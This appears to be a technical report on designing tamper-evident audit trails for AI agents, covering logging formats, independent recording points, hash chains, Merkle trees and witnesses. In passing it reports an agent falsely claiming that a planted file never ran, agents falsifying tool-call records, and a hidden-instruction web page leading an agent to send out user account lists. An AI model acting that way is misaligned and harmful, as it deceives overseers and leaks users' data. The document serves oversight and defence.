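Sharif's format has an optional field that resembles an idempotency key, called the nonce, which is a random value that must not repeat within a session. It helps detect copied records. But a retry gets a new nonce, whereas it must keep the same idempotency key, so the nonce would make the two payments look unrelated. The format also has a hash of each call's parameters, which is a better clue. A hash is a short digest that is always the same for the same content, so records 3 and 5 would have identical hashes.

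### Comparing the proposed formats

Of the five formats compared here, only PROV is a finished standard. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published it as a recommendation in 2013 to describe where data comes from. It links entities (such as an invoice), activities (such as a payment) and agents (people, organisations or software).

Sharif's Agent Audit Trail and Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture are both individual drafts with no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The September revision of Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft expires on 11 March 2027. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked for an IETF session that could have led to a working group, but the request was marked "Declined" on 6 July. In *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems*, Sato (2026) proposed a rival format for showing regulators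 how a company governed its agents. That version had an expiry date of 24 November.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project for monitoring software. Its basic unit, the span, records one operation with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers operations such as invoking an agent and executing a tool, but its status is still "Development". Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. Anyone searching a year of records may have to look for both the old and new names.

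Ojewale and colleagues' format is a research proposal, not a standard. They designed it mainly to cover a model's life from training through deployment, and built a small Python library to show that it works.

| Field | Sharif | Kühlewind and Birkholz | OpenTelemetry | W3C PROV | Ojewale and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event number and sequence | Both | Number only | Number only | Number only | Both |
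| Time | One time | One time | Start and end | Start and end | One time |
| Agent instance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | General "actor" field |
| Model and configuration version | Agent version; model optional | Optional, through attestation | Model and agent version | No set field | Yes, in detail |
| Task | Session only | Shared trace number | Shared trace number | As an activity or plan | No set field |
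| Parent event | Previous record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Previous record |
| Delegation chain | Handovers between agents | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Permission relied on | Type of credential | Scope and expiry | No | No set field | Approved scope of deployment |
| Exact input | Hash | Text or hash | Optional text | As a linked entity | Hash or summary |
| Tool call | Name and hash of parameters | Target and operation | Name and parameters | No set field | Free-form details |
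| Execution result | Status and hash of reply | In the service's record | Reply and error | As a linked entity | Hash of reply |
| State before and after | No | Permissions only | No | As versions of an entity | No |
| Human approval | Override; hash of what the person received | Yes, but no set field for the display | No | No set field | Owner, reason, limits and documents |

None of the five sets aside a field for an idempotency key.

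OpenTelemetry describes tool calls best. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, points out that OpenTelemetry's fields identify the software that ran but not who authorised it or under what constraints. The project's standard software also exports a span only after the operation ends, so if the harness crashed during a payment, the record of that payment would be lost.

Kühlewind and Birkholz cover authority best, but their sample action record includes neither parameters nor a result. They rely on the service's own records for the result. They describe all their field names as placeholders.

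Sharif's format is the most complete for a single agent, but it bans raw inputs and outputs from the trail, so a company that wants them has to keep them in a separate system. The format also uses "success" in two senses, to mean before an action that the agent may proceed and afterwards that the action worked. The draft's own example, a payment of 500 pounds, records the reply from the sanctions check but not the reply from the payment service, so an investigator would have no payment number to look up at the bank.

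The Singapore companion report assigns responsibilities for logging but doesn't propose a format. Agent developers should capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. The company that deploys the agent should set up logging for its own use, protect the logs and monitor them for alerts. If several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software is responsible for keeping their trails coherent. Casper and Mindermann (2026), two of the lead writers, present the report as a scientific consensus rather than a policy document, so it isn't binding. None of the five formats includes the rejected plans that the report calls for. Sharif's comes closest, with an optional count of the alternatives the agent considered.

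With so much still in draft, the invoice company would do best to settle its own thirteen fields, add the idempotency key, and convert the records to another format when an auditor or a tool requires it. Ojewale and colleagues combine a small common core with stricter rules for particular sectors, and one of their examples requires an approval record before any deployment. The company could similarly prevent the harness from opening a payment attempt without an intent and an approval.

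### How much storage the records need

An agent that makes 10,000 calls a day at 20 KB per call produces 200 MB of records a day, or 73 GB a year. The invoice agent would reach that rate with about 24 calls for each of its 412 invoices. Sharif estimates that 10,000 records a day would take up only 3.6 to 7.2 GB a year, because the records contain hashes instead of content. Sharif also expects compression to shrink such records to between a fifth and a tenth of their size, which would reduce the 73 GB to between 7 and 15 GB.

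Exact inputs can push the total far higher. Because each input contains the whole conversation so far, saving every one in full means saving the early parts over and over. If each of *n* calls adds 20 KB, the run takes up

20 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 KB

For 100 calls, this comes to 101 MB instead of 2 MB. A hundred such runs a day would fill about 3.7 terabytes a year. The harness can avoid this by saving each new piece of text once and listing, for every call, which pieces made up the input and in what order. When it replaces a long conversation with a shorter version, it should save the shorter version as a new piece and keep the original.

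## Where to record, so that no single record has to be trusted

The harness writes five of the seven records of the double payment. If it has a bug or someone has tampered with it, all five can be wrong in the same way and still agree with one another. But a payment request passes through several other systems before any money moves, and most of them can keep their own records. The table lists the main recording points, starting with the one closest to the model.

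| Recording point | What it records | What it misses | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The model's input, its tool calls and the replies it received | Requests that the harness dropped, changed or repeated | Anyone who controls the harness, and the agent if the file is in its sandbox |
| Harness log | Requests sent, retries, errors and approvals | Anything its programmers chose not to log, and everything after a request leaves | The harness's developers and administrators |
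| Sandbox's operating system | Programs started, files opened, connections made | The agent's reasons, and actions that run elsewhere | The machine's administrator, or an agent that gains the same rights |
| Network gateway | Time and destination of each connection, and whether the rules allowed it | The contents of encrypted traffic, and actions that stay inside the sandbox | The gateway's administrator |
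| Identity service | Who obtained a credential, when and with what limits | What the holder did with it | The identity service's administrators |
| System acted on | Requests received and changes made | The instruction behind a request, and requests that never arrived | Whoever operates the system |
| Outside party, such as a bank | The effect on its own books | What the company intended or approved | Only that party |

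The transcript and the harness log are easy to confuse, but both are needed to tell a model's mistake from a harness fault. According to *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026), a harness may never dispatch a command the model requested, or may return only part of the output.

Records kept by the servers an agent contacts have a similar limit. *EnvOS* (2026) notes that a server's access log can show that the server returned a page without proving that the agent received it. A delivery log can show that the agent received the page, but not that the page influenced the model. If the invoice agent pays into a forged account, the mail server's log may show that the harness fetched the forged email, but only the model's exact input shows that the text reached the model.

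### Why independent evidence counts for more

PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a financial auditing standard from the board that oversees auditors of US-listed companies, generally treats evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as more reliable than evidence from inside it alone. FRC's *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), the UK edition of the equivalent international standard, International Standard on Auditing 500, gives the same rule but allows for exceptions, such as an independent source that doesn't know the subject. IAASB (2026), which sets the international standard, began consulting on a revised version in August.

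An audit of an agent examines both the agent and its harness, so if the question is whether a payment went through, the payment service's log is better evidence than the transcript. Which record is better depends on the question, though. If the question is how many payments the finance manager approved, the company's own approval record is better evidence than the bank's ledger.

Both standards also warn that more evidence doesn't make up for poor quality. This matters because companies often have several logs with one origin. Suppose the harness writes the transcript, sends data to a monitoring tool and fills the dashboard's database. If it misses one request in 100, all three records lack the same requests. Two separate observers that each miss one request in 100, for unrelated reasons, would both miss only one in 10,000. Storing logs in different places doesn't make them independent, so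 an investigator has to trace each one back to the component that first observed the event.

An outside document can also lose its independence if it passes through the system being checked. When a company gives an auditor electronic information it received from someone else, AS 1105 requires the auditor to test whether the company modified it, or to test the controls that would prevent this. If the invoice agent downloads the bank statement, the harness could have changed it. The program that wrote record 7 in the double payment should therefore have its own login at the bank and run on a machine the harness can't reach.

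### What a second writer finds

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks in *Hearsay* and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework's own software. To show why detecting later changes to the record doesn't solve this, they gave one harness a hash chain, which links each entry to the previous one so that any edit shows up. They then made the harness write false entries as it ran. The chain passed verification on all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them.

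They also found a fault they hadn't planted. SWE-agent, a widely used programming harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sent several, the harness rejected the reply, prompted it for a single call and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 saved records in one set of runs looked complete but lacked tool calls that the model had made.

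The researchers found the gap because they kept a second ledger outside the harness. It logged all traffic between the harness and the model, the programs started and the files changed. A short program compared the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. An entry found only in the ledger had been omitted from the harness's record, and an entry found only in the harness's record had been invented or rewritten. Using rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. AI models that looked for alterations in the harness's record alone, on an earlier set of runs, did far worse. One noticed 49%, and another reached 85% only by also flagging 42% of the untouched records.

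The ledger needs both the model traffic and the log of programs. In a further test, the researchers altered a harness to tell the model that a failing software test had passed. The false result appeared in the model traffic as well as the record. But the test program had returned an error code when it ended, so the log of programs exposed the false result in all 11 runs in which the test failed.

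Whoever operates the ledger could still rewrite it. To check for this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. The study used programming tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not hold for an agent that works all day on invoices. The method should still work, because such an agent also has to call a model and act on other systems.

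Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends taking evidence of completion from the point where the effect occurs, for example by rereading the system's state, and never from the agent's own assertion. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes a trial in which the agent reported that a planted file had never run, although independent file-system logs showed 19 executions.

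### The double payment at each recording point

The next table assumes that the payment tool runs inside the sandbox. If it runs elsewhere, the sandbox's operating system has no record of the payment.

| Recording point | Record for invoice 2291 | Does the harness write it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Two requests, one timeout, one success | Yes |
| Harness log | The same, plus any automatic retries it logs | Yes |
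| Sandbox's operating system | Two connections by the payment tool, at 10:02:11 and 10:02:44 | No |
| Network gateway | Two permitted connections to the payment service | No |
| Identity service | One access token for payment credential 19, valid for both requests | No |
| Payment service | Two requests executed, as payments 801 and 802 | No |
| Bank | Two debits of 48,000 euros | No |

The gateway's log helps establish whose fault the double payment was. If the gateway had logged a single connection, the payment service might have executed one request twice, and the company could have asked the service to put things right. But a single connection would not have proved this, because a program can send several requests over one connection. If the gateway also logged the size of each reply, the company could check whether the missing reply reached its network. If it did, the reply was lost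 between the gateway and the harness.

Two log entries can also come from a single payment that the software recorded twice. The bank balance shows whether this happened, because it falls by 96,000 euros only if the money left twice.

The second payment was a mistake because the manager approved only one. That fact comes from record 1 and appears in none of the last five rows. If the harness also ran the approval screen, the company's only evidence of what the manager agreed to would come from the harness.

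### Shared credentials and borrowed accounts

A record from an independent system is much less useful if it names the wrong actor. Kubo's *We Couldn't Reconstruct What an AI Agent Did to Our Kubernetes API* (2026) describes an agent on Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines. The team saw signs that the agent had changed something, but the audit log showed only that a service account (an account for software) had called the system at a certain time. Several agent tasks shared that account or reused the same access token, so they all appeared under one name.

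The same would happen if twelve copies of the invoice agent shared payment credential 19. The payment service would attribute payments 801 and 802 to the credential, and an investigator would have to match times against the harness log to work out which copy had sent them. That works if only one copy was active at 10:02:44, but not if five were. Either way, the answer would depend on the harness again. Nobody can add the missing identity to old entries, so the company should issue each copy its own credential, which expires when the task ends, and record which copy received it.

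An agent that works under a person's account causes a worse problem, because the records look complete. The identity service, the payment service and the bank may all name the finance manager if the invoice agent logs in as the manager. Their logs are separate, but all three took the name from the same login, so they count as only one source for who made the payment. The manager would have trouble proving that it was the agent.

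OAuth, a common system for granting software access to accounts, has an extension called token exchange, whose tokens can name both the person and the software acting for that person. They can also list earlier actors if the authority was delegated more than once. This helps an investigator only if the service that receives the token logs both names.

Subagents also split the evidence. The main agent's transcript usually contains the job it handed over and the summary it got back, while the subagent's tool calls are in a separate transcript. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that existing logs can record each component in detail and still miss the interactions between agents. The agent instance and parent event fields connect the two transcripts. Without them, an investigator who finds a strange payment by a subagent may be unable to tell which of twenty parent tasks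 it belonged to.

### Missing contents and deleted sandboxes

Kubo's team had a second problem, which was how much detail the Kubernetes audit log held. Kubernetes has four audit levels. "None" records nothing, "Metadata" records who did what to which resource and when, "Request" adds the contents of the request, and "RequestResponse" adds the reply. Many installations stay close to "Metadata" to save storage. At that level the log shows that an agent updated a configuration, but not which setting it changed or to what value. For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be an entry showing that supplier 118's details had changed, without the new account number.

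The company has to choose the level of detail in advance, and could record full contents for changes and only metadata for reads. Request contents can include passwords and personal data, which AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* advises companies to remove before storing the entry. Removing all such data could lose an account number that an investigator needs. The company could keep such fields in an encrypted store that few people can read.

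A company may delete a sandbox minutes after the job ends, along with any log inside it, so the log has to be sent out of the sandbox while the agent is still working. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to audit what an AI coding agent...* (2026) describes how its OpenShell software keeps logs in a gateway hosted by the company using it. The software records each attempted connection's destination, the program responsible and whether the rules allowed it. It also keeps a history of which rules were in force.

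Systems also reuse network addresses and process numbers. The address that belonged to one sandbox at 10:02 may belong to another by noon. Without a record of which sandbox held which address and when, an investigator can trace an entry in a gateway log to the wrong agent.

### Actions inside another organisation's systems

When an agent acts on someone else's systems, the company records the request and the other organisation records what followed. The other organisation's record may not identify the agent. The security company Elastic, writing about the Hugging Face break-in, notes that commands an attacker runs through a hijacked program can look like the activity of a legitimate service account. To follow such an intruder, Elastic recommends combining records from the machines with the audit logs of Kubernetes and the cloud provider.

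A company can rarely demand such records from a stranger, but it can agree on access with regular partners. The invoice company's contract with the payment service could specify which fields the service logs, how long it keeps them and how fast it hands them over after a dispute. The FRC standard notes that some electronic information can't be retrieved after a certain period, and that auditors may need to ask for it to be kept. An investigator should therefore ask outside parties on the first day to preserve their records, before knowing which ones will be useful.

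### How a trace identifier travels and where it stops

The first system to handle a piece of work assigns it a number, called a trace identifier, and every later system copies that number into its own log. AWS recommends including it in each log entry, along with identifiers for the agent and the session. Under Trace Context, the web standard for passing on trace identifiers, the number has 32 hexadecimal digits and is sent in a header, a labelled line at the top of each web request. The header also contains a second number, which identifies the operation that sent the request.

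For invoice 2291, the harness would create the identifier when the task starts and pass it to the payment tool with each call. The tool would put it in the header of its request to the payment service. If every system logged the identifier, an investigator could search for it once and get the whole path, including both attempts.

In practice the chain often breaks. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with Langfuse, a tool that collects traces from applications. An agent's script wrote and renamed a file, which an unrelated monitoring program later read. Langfuse's trace didn't include the monitoring program, because a file has no header to carry the identifier and nobody had set that program up to report to Langfuse. The chain also breaks at scripts that an agent writes during a run, unless the harness passes them the identifier and they pass it on. Queues and emails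 break it too if the software that reads them starts a new trace. A harness that restarts after a crash may also create a new identifier for the same invoice.

Banks don't accept web headers from their customers' agents, but many payment formats have a field that can hold a reference. Euro transfers under the SEPA scheme include an end-to-end reference of up to 35 characters, which the banks pass along unchanged. If the company put "invoice-2291-payment-1" there and the payment service passed it on, both debits would have the same reference, and an investigator could spot the duplicate from the bank's ledger alone.

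The sender chooses the identifier, and a faulty harness can attach the wrong one. An investigator can use matching identifiers to decide where to look, but a match doesn't prove that two events belong together.

### Recording from the operating system

System-level capture avoids some of these breaks because it doesn't rely on the harness or the agent's scripts to report anything. The newer tools use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a process opening a file.

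*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that copies an agent's traffic with its model just before encryption and just after decryption, and logs the programs, files and connections that follow. The tool links an event to a model reply by checking whether the program descends from the agent's own process, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and whether names or commands in the reply reappear in the event. In one test, a web page with hidden instructions made a programming agent send a list of the machine's user accounts to an outside server. The tool merged 521 events into 37, and a second AI model identified the attack from those 37.

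This method fails for delayed actions. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that follows an attacker's instruction to schedule a script to run every hour. An hour later, the computer's scheduler starts the script, which opens a connection to the attacker. The scheduler doesn't descend from the agent's process, and the time window has already closed. AgentLoupe labels every file the agent writes with the number of the model exchange that led to the write, and any program that later opens the file inherits the label. In the test, these labels linked the connection to the attacker back to the original request.

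Agent-Warden follows files in a similar way but doesn't read the model traffic. It reconstructed the expected chain in all 120 test runs. The measured slowdowns are small:

| Tool | Workload | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Three programming tasks, three runs each | 0.4% to 4.9% |
| AgentSight, as measured by Bao and colleagues | Three programming tasks, five runs each | 1.7% to 4.5% |
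| AgentLoupe | The same tasks and number of runs | 4.5% to 8.0% |
| Agent-Warden | A synthetic burst of file and program activity | 0.2% to 3.5% |

The tools' accuracy is less certain than their overhead. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often their labels link unrelated events or miss real links. Agent-Warden's file labels disappear when the machine restarts, and it can't follow some faster ways of reading files. All three tools need administrator control of the machine, so a company can't use them if its agent runs on a supplier's servers.

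It is also hard to infer purpose from low-level events. Bao and colleagues observe that adding a job to the scheduler is harmless or malicious depending on the request behind it. AgentSight and AgentLoupe capture that request and use a second model to judge whether the events fit it, but that judgment is an interpretation and needs checking like any other. In the invoice case, the operating system would record two connections by the same program to the same service, which would look the same as payments for two separate invoices.

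When an agent can only call a fixed payment tool, the service's log and the bank's ledger cover most of what system-level capture would add. System-level capture is much more useful when an agent can write and run its own scripts, because a single tool call such as "run script" can lead to hundreds of actions that the transcript doesn't list.

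## Protecting records from alteration, loss and early deletion

The company may not look at its records of the double payment until months after 18 June. By then, an employee could have changed an amount to hide a mistake, a disk could have failed, or a routine clean-up could have deleted the file. Cryptography can reveal that the amount was changed, and a copy stored elsewhere can replace the records lost on the disk. To prevent early deletion, the company has to decide how long to keep each kind of record.

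### How a hash chain works

In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the record before it. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, whose results are 64 characters long, but a toy version works the same way. To get a record's hash, multiply the previous record's hash by 7, add the amount in euros and keep the last four digits. A log of three payments would look like this:

| Record | Amount in euros | Previous record's hash, stored in this record | This record's own hash |
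|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,340 | 0000 | 2340 |
| 2 | 48,000 | 2340 | 4380 |
| 3 | 9,515 | 4380 | 0175 |

Suppose someone later changes the amount in record 2 to 4,800 euros. An auditor who recalculates that record's hash gets 7 × 2,340 + 4,800 = 21,180, which shortens to 1180. Record 3 still contains 4380, so the hashes don't match. Changing record 3 to match would give it a new hash too, 7775 instead of 0175.

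Detecting changes therefore depends on the latest hash. If the auditor noted 0175 on the day, nobody can change any of the three records unnoticed. Without a copy of that hash outside the company, the chain shows only that the file is consistent with itself.

The toy version would miss a change from 48,000 to 38,000 euros, because the last four digits stay the same. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same hash. But the hash also changes with trivial differences, such as the order in which a program writes the fields. Sharif's draft format therefore converts every record to a standard form before hashing it.

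A hash chain shows that a stored record hasn't changed since an outside party saved a later hash from the chain. It doesn't show that the harness recorded everything. It also doesn't show that a record was true when the harness wrote it, which is why the false entries in Dai and colleagues' experiment passed verification.

### Protecting the records from before a break-in

An intruder who takes over the machine that writes the log also gets any secret key stored there. The log therefore needs a property that Bellare and Yee called "forward integrity" in a 1997 technical report. It means that the intruder still can't alter records written before the takeover without detection.

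Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, achieve this by changing the key after every record:

1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret starting key, A₀.
2. For record *j*, the logging machine extends the hash chain and seals the result with the current key, A*ⱼ*. The seal is a short code that only someone with the key can produce.
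3. The logging machine calculates the next key, A*ⱼ*₊₁ = hash(A*ⱼ*), and permanently erases A*ⱼ*.
4. When the trusted machine receives the log, it starts from A₀, recalculates all the keys and checks the seals.

Hashing works in only one direction. An intruder who finds A₅₀₀ can calculate A₅₀₁ but not A₄₉₉, and so can't forge the seals on earlier records. The intruder could delete those records, but the trusted machine would detect the deletion at its next contact with the log.

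Schneier and Kelsey say their method can't protect records written after an intruder takes over the machine, because the intruder then controls what it writes. They also say that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, which requires storage that can't be erased, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. If a machine has a fast, reliable and permanent connection to a trusted one, they say it should send each record there as it writes it. Most companies' agents run on machines with such a connection, so the invoice company could send its records out immediately and use the changing keys to protect records written during network outages.

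### Checking one record among a million

To check a single record in a hash chain, an auditor needs the hashes of all the records after it. In a log of a million records with 32-byte hashes, that is up to 32 MB. A Merkle tree reduces this to 640 bytes.

To build the tree, the log operator hashes the records in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, is left. Changing any record changes the root. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies such a log for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity, and includes an example with seven records.

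An auditor who has the root can check that record 4 is in the log. The operator sends record 4 and an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes: one for record 3, one for records 1 and 2 together, and one for records 5 to 7 together. The auditor hashes record 4, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and should arrive at the root.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. If the auditor noted the root when the log had four records and it now has seven, the operator has to send just one hash, for records 5 to 7. If the old root combined with this hash gives the new root, the first four records are unchanged and in the same order.

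Proofs grow slowly because each extra level of the tree doubles its capacity. For *n* records, an inclusion proof needs at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up, and a consistency proof at most one more. A million records need 20 levels, so with 32-byte hashes the limits are

20 × 32 = 640 bytes for inclusion, and 21 × 32 = 672 bytes for consistency.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a similar tree, tested on 80 million events. Its proofs were 3 KB, where a hash chain might need 800 MB. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single core, so it could add the invoice agent's 10,000 daily calls in about six seconds.

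These proofs are useful only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will check a record can tamper with it undetected. An operator could also keep two versions of the log and show them to different people, and each version would pass its own checks. The Certificate Transparency specification doesn't solve this problem and says that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. To detect conflicting versions, someone outside has to compare the roots that different people received.

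### Signatures, write-once storage and outside copies

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key produced a record and that nobody has changed it since. Because agents falsified some tool-call records in July 2026, the signing key must be kept where neither the agent nor any program it can modify can reach it. At the top three of the five trust levels in Sharif's draft, a separate component such as a gateway should write the records and sign them with its own key. A signed record can still be false if the harness gives the gateway false information.

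Access to the store needs the same separation. *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (Darinor, 2026), a practitioner's blog post, recommends giving the harness a credential that can only add records and reviewers a different one for reading them. It also warns against keeping the trail in a database that the agent can reach through one of its tools.

Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a record before a set date. A fire could still destroy the storage, so the company needs a second copy of the record at another site.

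*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) proposes sending an outside party only a small signed summary of the log, called a checkpoint, because a full copy would also give that party the company's bank details and emails. The checkpoint contains the number of records, a value calculated from all their hashes, the same two items from the previous checkpoint, and the time. The proposal is a draft by one person that expires on 4 March 2027.

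The outside party, called a witness, signs a checkpoint only if it extends the last one it accepted. Transparency.dev describes the same check for public logs. Mih's draft requires the witness to refuse to sign if the check fails, and to treat the failure as evidence that someone altered the log. The draft doesn't count a witness run by the company.

A witnessed checkpoint proves that each record existed by a certain time and that nobody has since removed or reordered the records before it. If the company sends a checkpoint every ten minutes, the 10:02:44 payment request gets this protection at about 10:10. Until then, outsiders have to trust the company's account of the record. The witness never sees the records, so it can't confirm their contents or replace them if the company loses them.

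### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and an outside commitment in one system, and measures the cost of each. Its recorder intercepts every tool call and saves eight fields:

- the action the model proposed
- the policy checks
- any human approval
- the command that ran
- its effects
- the information the agent drew on
- the versions of the code
- any delegation from another agent

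It leaves out the model's reasoning text, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it.

The recorder can encrypt the contents of each event and store them separately, so that the hash chain contains only their hash and some basic facts such as the time. After every 100 events it builds a Merkle tree with root M*ₜ* and calculates

R*ₜ* = hash(M*ₜ*, R*ₜ*₋₁)

where R*ₜ*₋₁ is the result for the previous batch. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next result no longer fits. The system publishes each 32-byte result on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single operator can rewrite it.

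The researchers altered a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and counted how many changes each version of the system detected.

| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | All of these and a blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

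The hash chain alone missed changes to the last event, because no later event contained its hash. None of the versions raised a false alarm. These results confirm that the design works as intended under the paper's assumptions, but give little evidence of how well it would work against a real intruder.

Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. For the event that completes each batch, the system also has to prepare and sign a blockchain transaction, which took about 30 milliseconds, far less than any payment request takes. At 10,000 events a day, the records would take up about 1.9 GB a year.

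The paper projects blockchain fees of 2.30 dollars per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, and 6,885 dollars on Ethereum itself. The invoice agent's fees would be about 84 dollars a year on the cheaper network and about 251,000 dollars on Ethereum. These figures assume fixed fees and exchange rates, but both fluctuate. Larger batches cost less but leave new events unprotected for longer. The invoice agent would take about 14 minutes on average to fill a batch of 100.

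The structured fields also make searches more precise. In a simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. A search of the dedicated field returned only that match. The advantage would be somewhat smaller over a mature logging product, which would also have searchable fields.

### Blockchain or a simpler witness

The main argument for a blockchain is that the parties don't have to agree in advance on whom to trust. If two companies' agents deal with each other for the first time and the companies later dispute an order, they may have no witness that both accept. *Agent Flight Recorder* compares five options and finds that only the blockchain covers this case.

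Most companies have an easier problem. The invoice company, for example, already has an outside auditor, and the two could choose a witness together. *Agent Flight Recorder* itself concludes that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a public log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for parties that have agreed on an auditor. But a timestamping service proves only that a hash existed at a certain time. Unlike Mih's witness, it doesn't check that each new hash extends the previous one.

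The paper's experiments included no alternative to a blockchain, so they don't show that a blockchain detects more than a witness would. The system caught the second version of the log by comparing that version's hashes with those published earlier. A witness with the same earlier hashes would have found the same mismatches.

A blockchain doesn't remove the need for agreements either. The other party has to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder and be able to obtain the records and proofs. If the company loses the records, the published hash proves that a log existed, but the log can't be recovered from it.

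A witness could go out of business or collude with the company. Using two unrelated witnesses reduces both risks. If their proofs are about as large as those of Certificate Transparency, a checkpoint every ten minutes would add less than 100 KB a day for each witness. Valsorda notes that compatible tools and public infrastructure for such logs already exist, so the company wouldn't have to write all the software itself. A witness suits the invoice company better than a blockchain, which makes sense mainly between parties that have no one they both trust.

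### Detecting missing records

These methods all protect only records that exist. *Agent Flight Recorder* cannot detect an action that bypasses the recorder, and the paper lists completeness as a non-goal. Mih's checkpoints can prove that nothing is missing between two records in the log, but not that the company entered every record or that it keeps no other log. The company needs separate checks for omissions.

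The harness should assign sequence numbers to records before sending them to the central store. If the store numbers records as they arrive, a record lost on the way leaves no gap in the sequence. After a crash, Sharif's draft requires a recovery record that documents the gap, so that a later reader doesn't assume the agent was inactive.

A heartbeat is a record that the harness sends at fixed intervals even if nothing has happened. Suppose it sends one every minute with the number of the latest event. Sixty heartbeats in a row with the same number mean the harness ran for an hour and recorded no events, but if no heartbeats arrive for an hour, nobody knows what happened. Heartbeats also help count lost records. If the latest heartbeat gives event 5,218 but the store's last record is 5,213, five records are missing. Mih's draft applies the same idea to checkpoints by having the company declare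 the longest interval between them, so the witness can tell when one is overdue.

The company can also match the record of each attempt's start with the record of its end. If the harness recorded the start of 413 payment attempts in a day but the end of only 412, one payment has no recorded result, and someone has to check with the payment service.

None of these checks can detect a payment with no records at all. Only comparing the records with an independent source, such as the bank's ledger, can reveal it. For future work, *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests running the recording gateway on hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. They could then check that the company hadn't replaced the gateway with a version that skips some actions. The researchers acknowledge that even this would not guarantee a complete record.

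Omissions are a particular risk when an auditor sees only part of a log. If the auditor asks for all payments to supplier 118 and receives eleven records, a twelfth may have been left out. The thesis *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data* lists the ability to check an excerpt for omissions among the features a logging scheme should have. Crosby and Wallach label the branches of their tree with attributes of the events below them, so the log operator can prove that search results include every matching record.

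### When logging fails

Whether an agent should act while the record store is down depends on the stakes. Schneier and Kelsey leave a similar choice to the designer. A high-security system might do nothing while the logging machine waits for the trusted machine to confirm a new log, but other systems could allow some actions.

Blocking every action when logging fails would make the logging system a single point of failure for the whole business. But if the invoice agent spreads its 412 invoices over an eight-hour day, a 20-minute outage delays only about 17 payments, while a single unrecorded payment could take days to investigate.

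A reasonable rule is for the harness to block irreversible actions until it has confirmation that their records are safe. Actions that limit damage should be an exception. For example, an agent freezing a stolen payment credential shouldn't have to wait for the log to recover. The harness can save a temporary record locally, and a person can add a note of what happened.

Losing contact with the witness is less serious than losing the record store, because the company still has its own records. *Agent Flight Recorder* lets agents continue when the blockchain is unavailable, which gives an intruder longer to change recent records unnoticed. The company could also let its agents continue for, say, an hour, and then stop large payments until the witness has signed a new checkpoint.

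### How long model providers keep data

A model provider's copy of the agent's inputs and outputs can serve as independent evidence, but it doesn't last long. OpenAI may keep data from its API, the interface through which other software uses its models, for up to 30 days, according to the terms that ConductAtlas reproduces. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* also gives 30 days for its API, with exceptions for services where the customer controls how long data is kept, separate agreements, enforcement of its usage policy and legal requirements.

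Some customers have zero data retention instead. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises not to keep prompts or responses after processing a request. Customers need OpenAI's approval for this. Under Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company stores nothing after returning the response except the results of its automated safety checks and anything kept to comply with the law or combat misuse.

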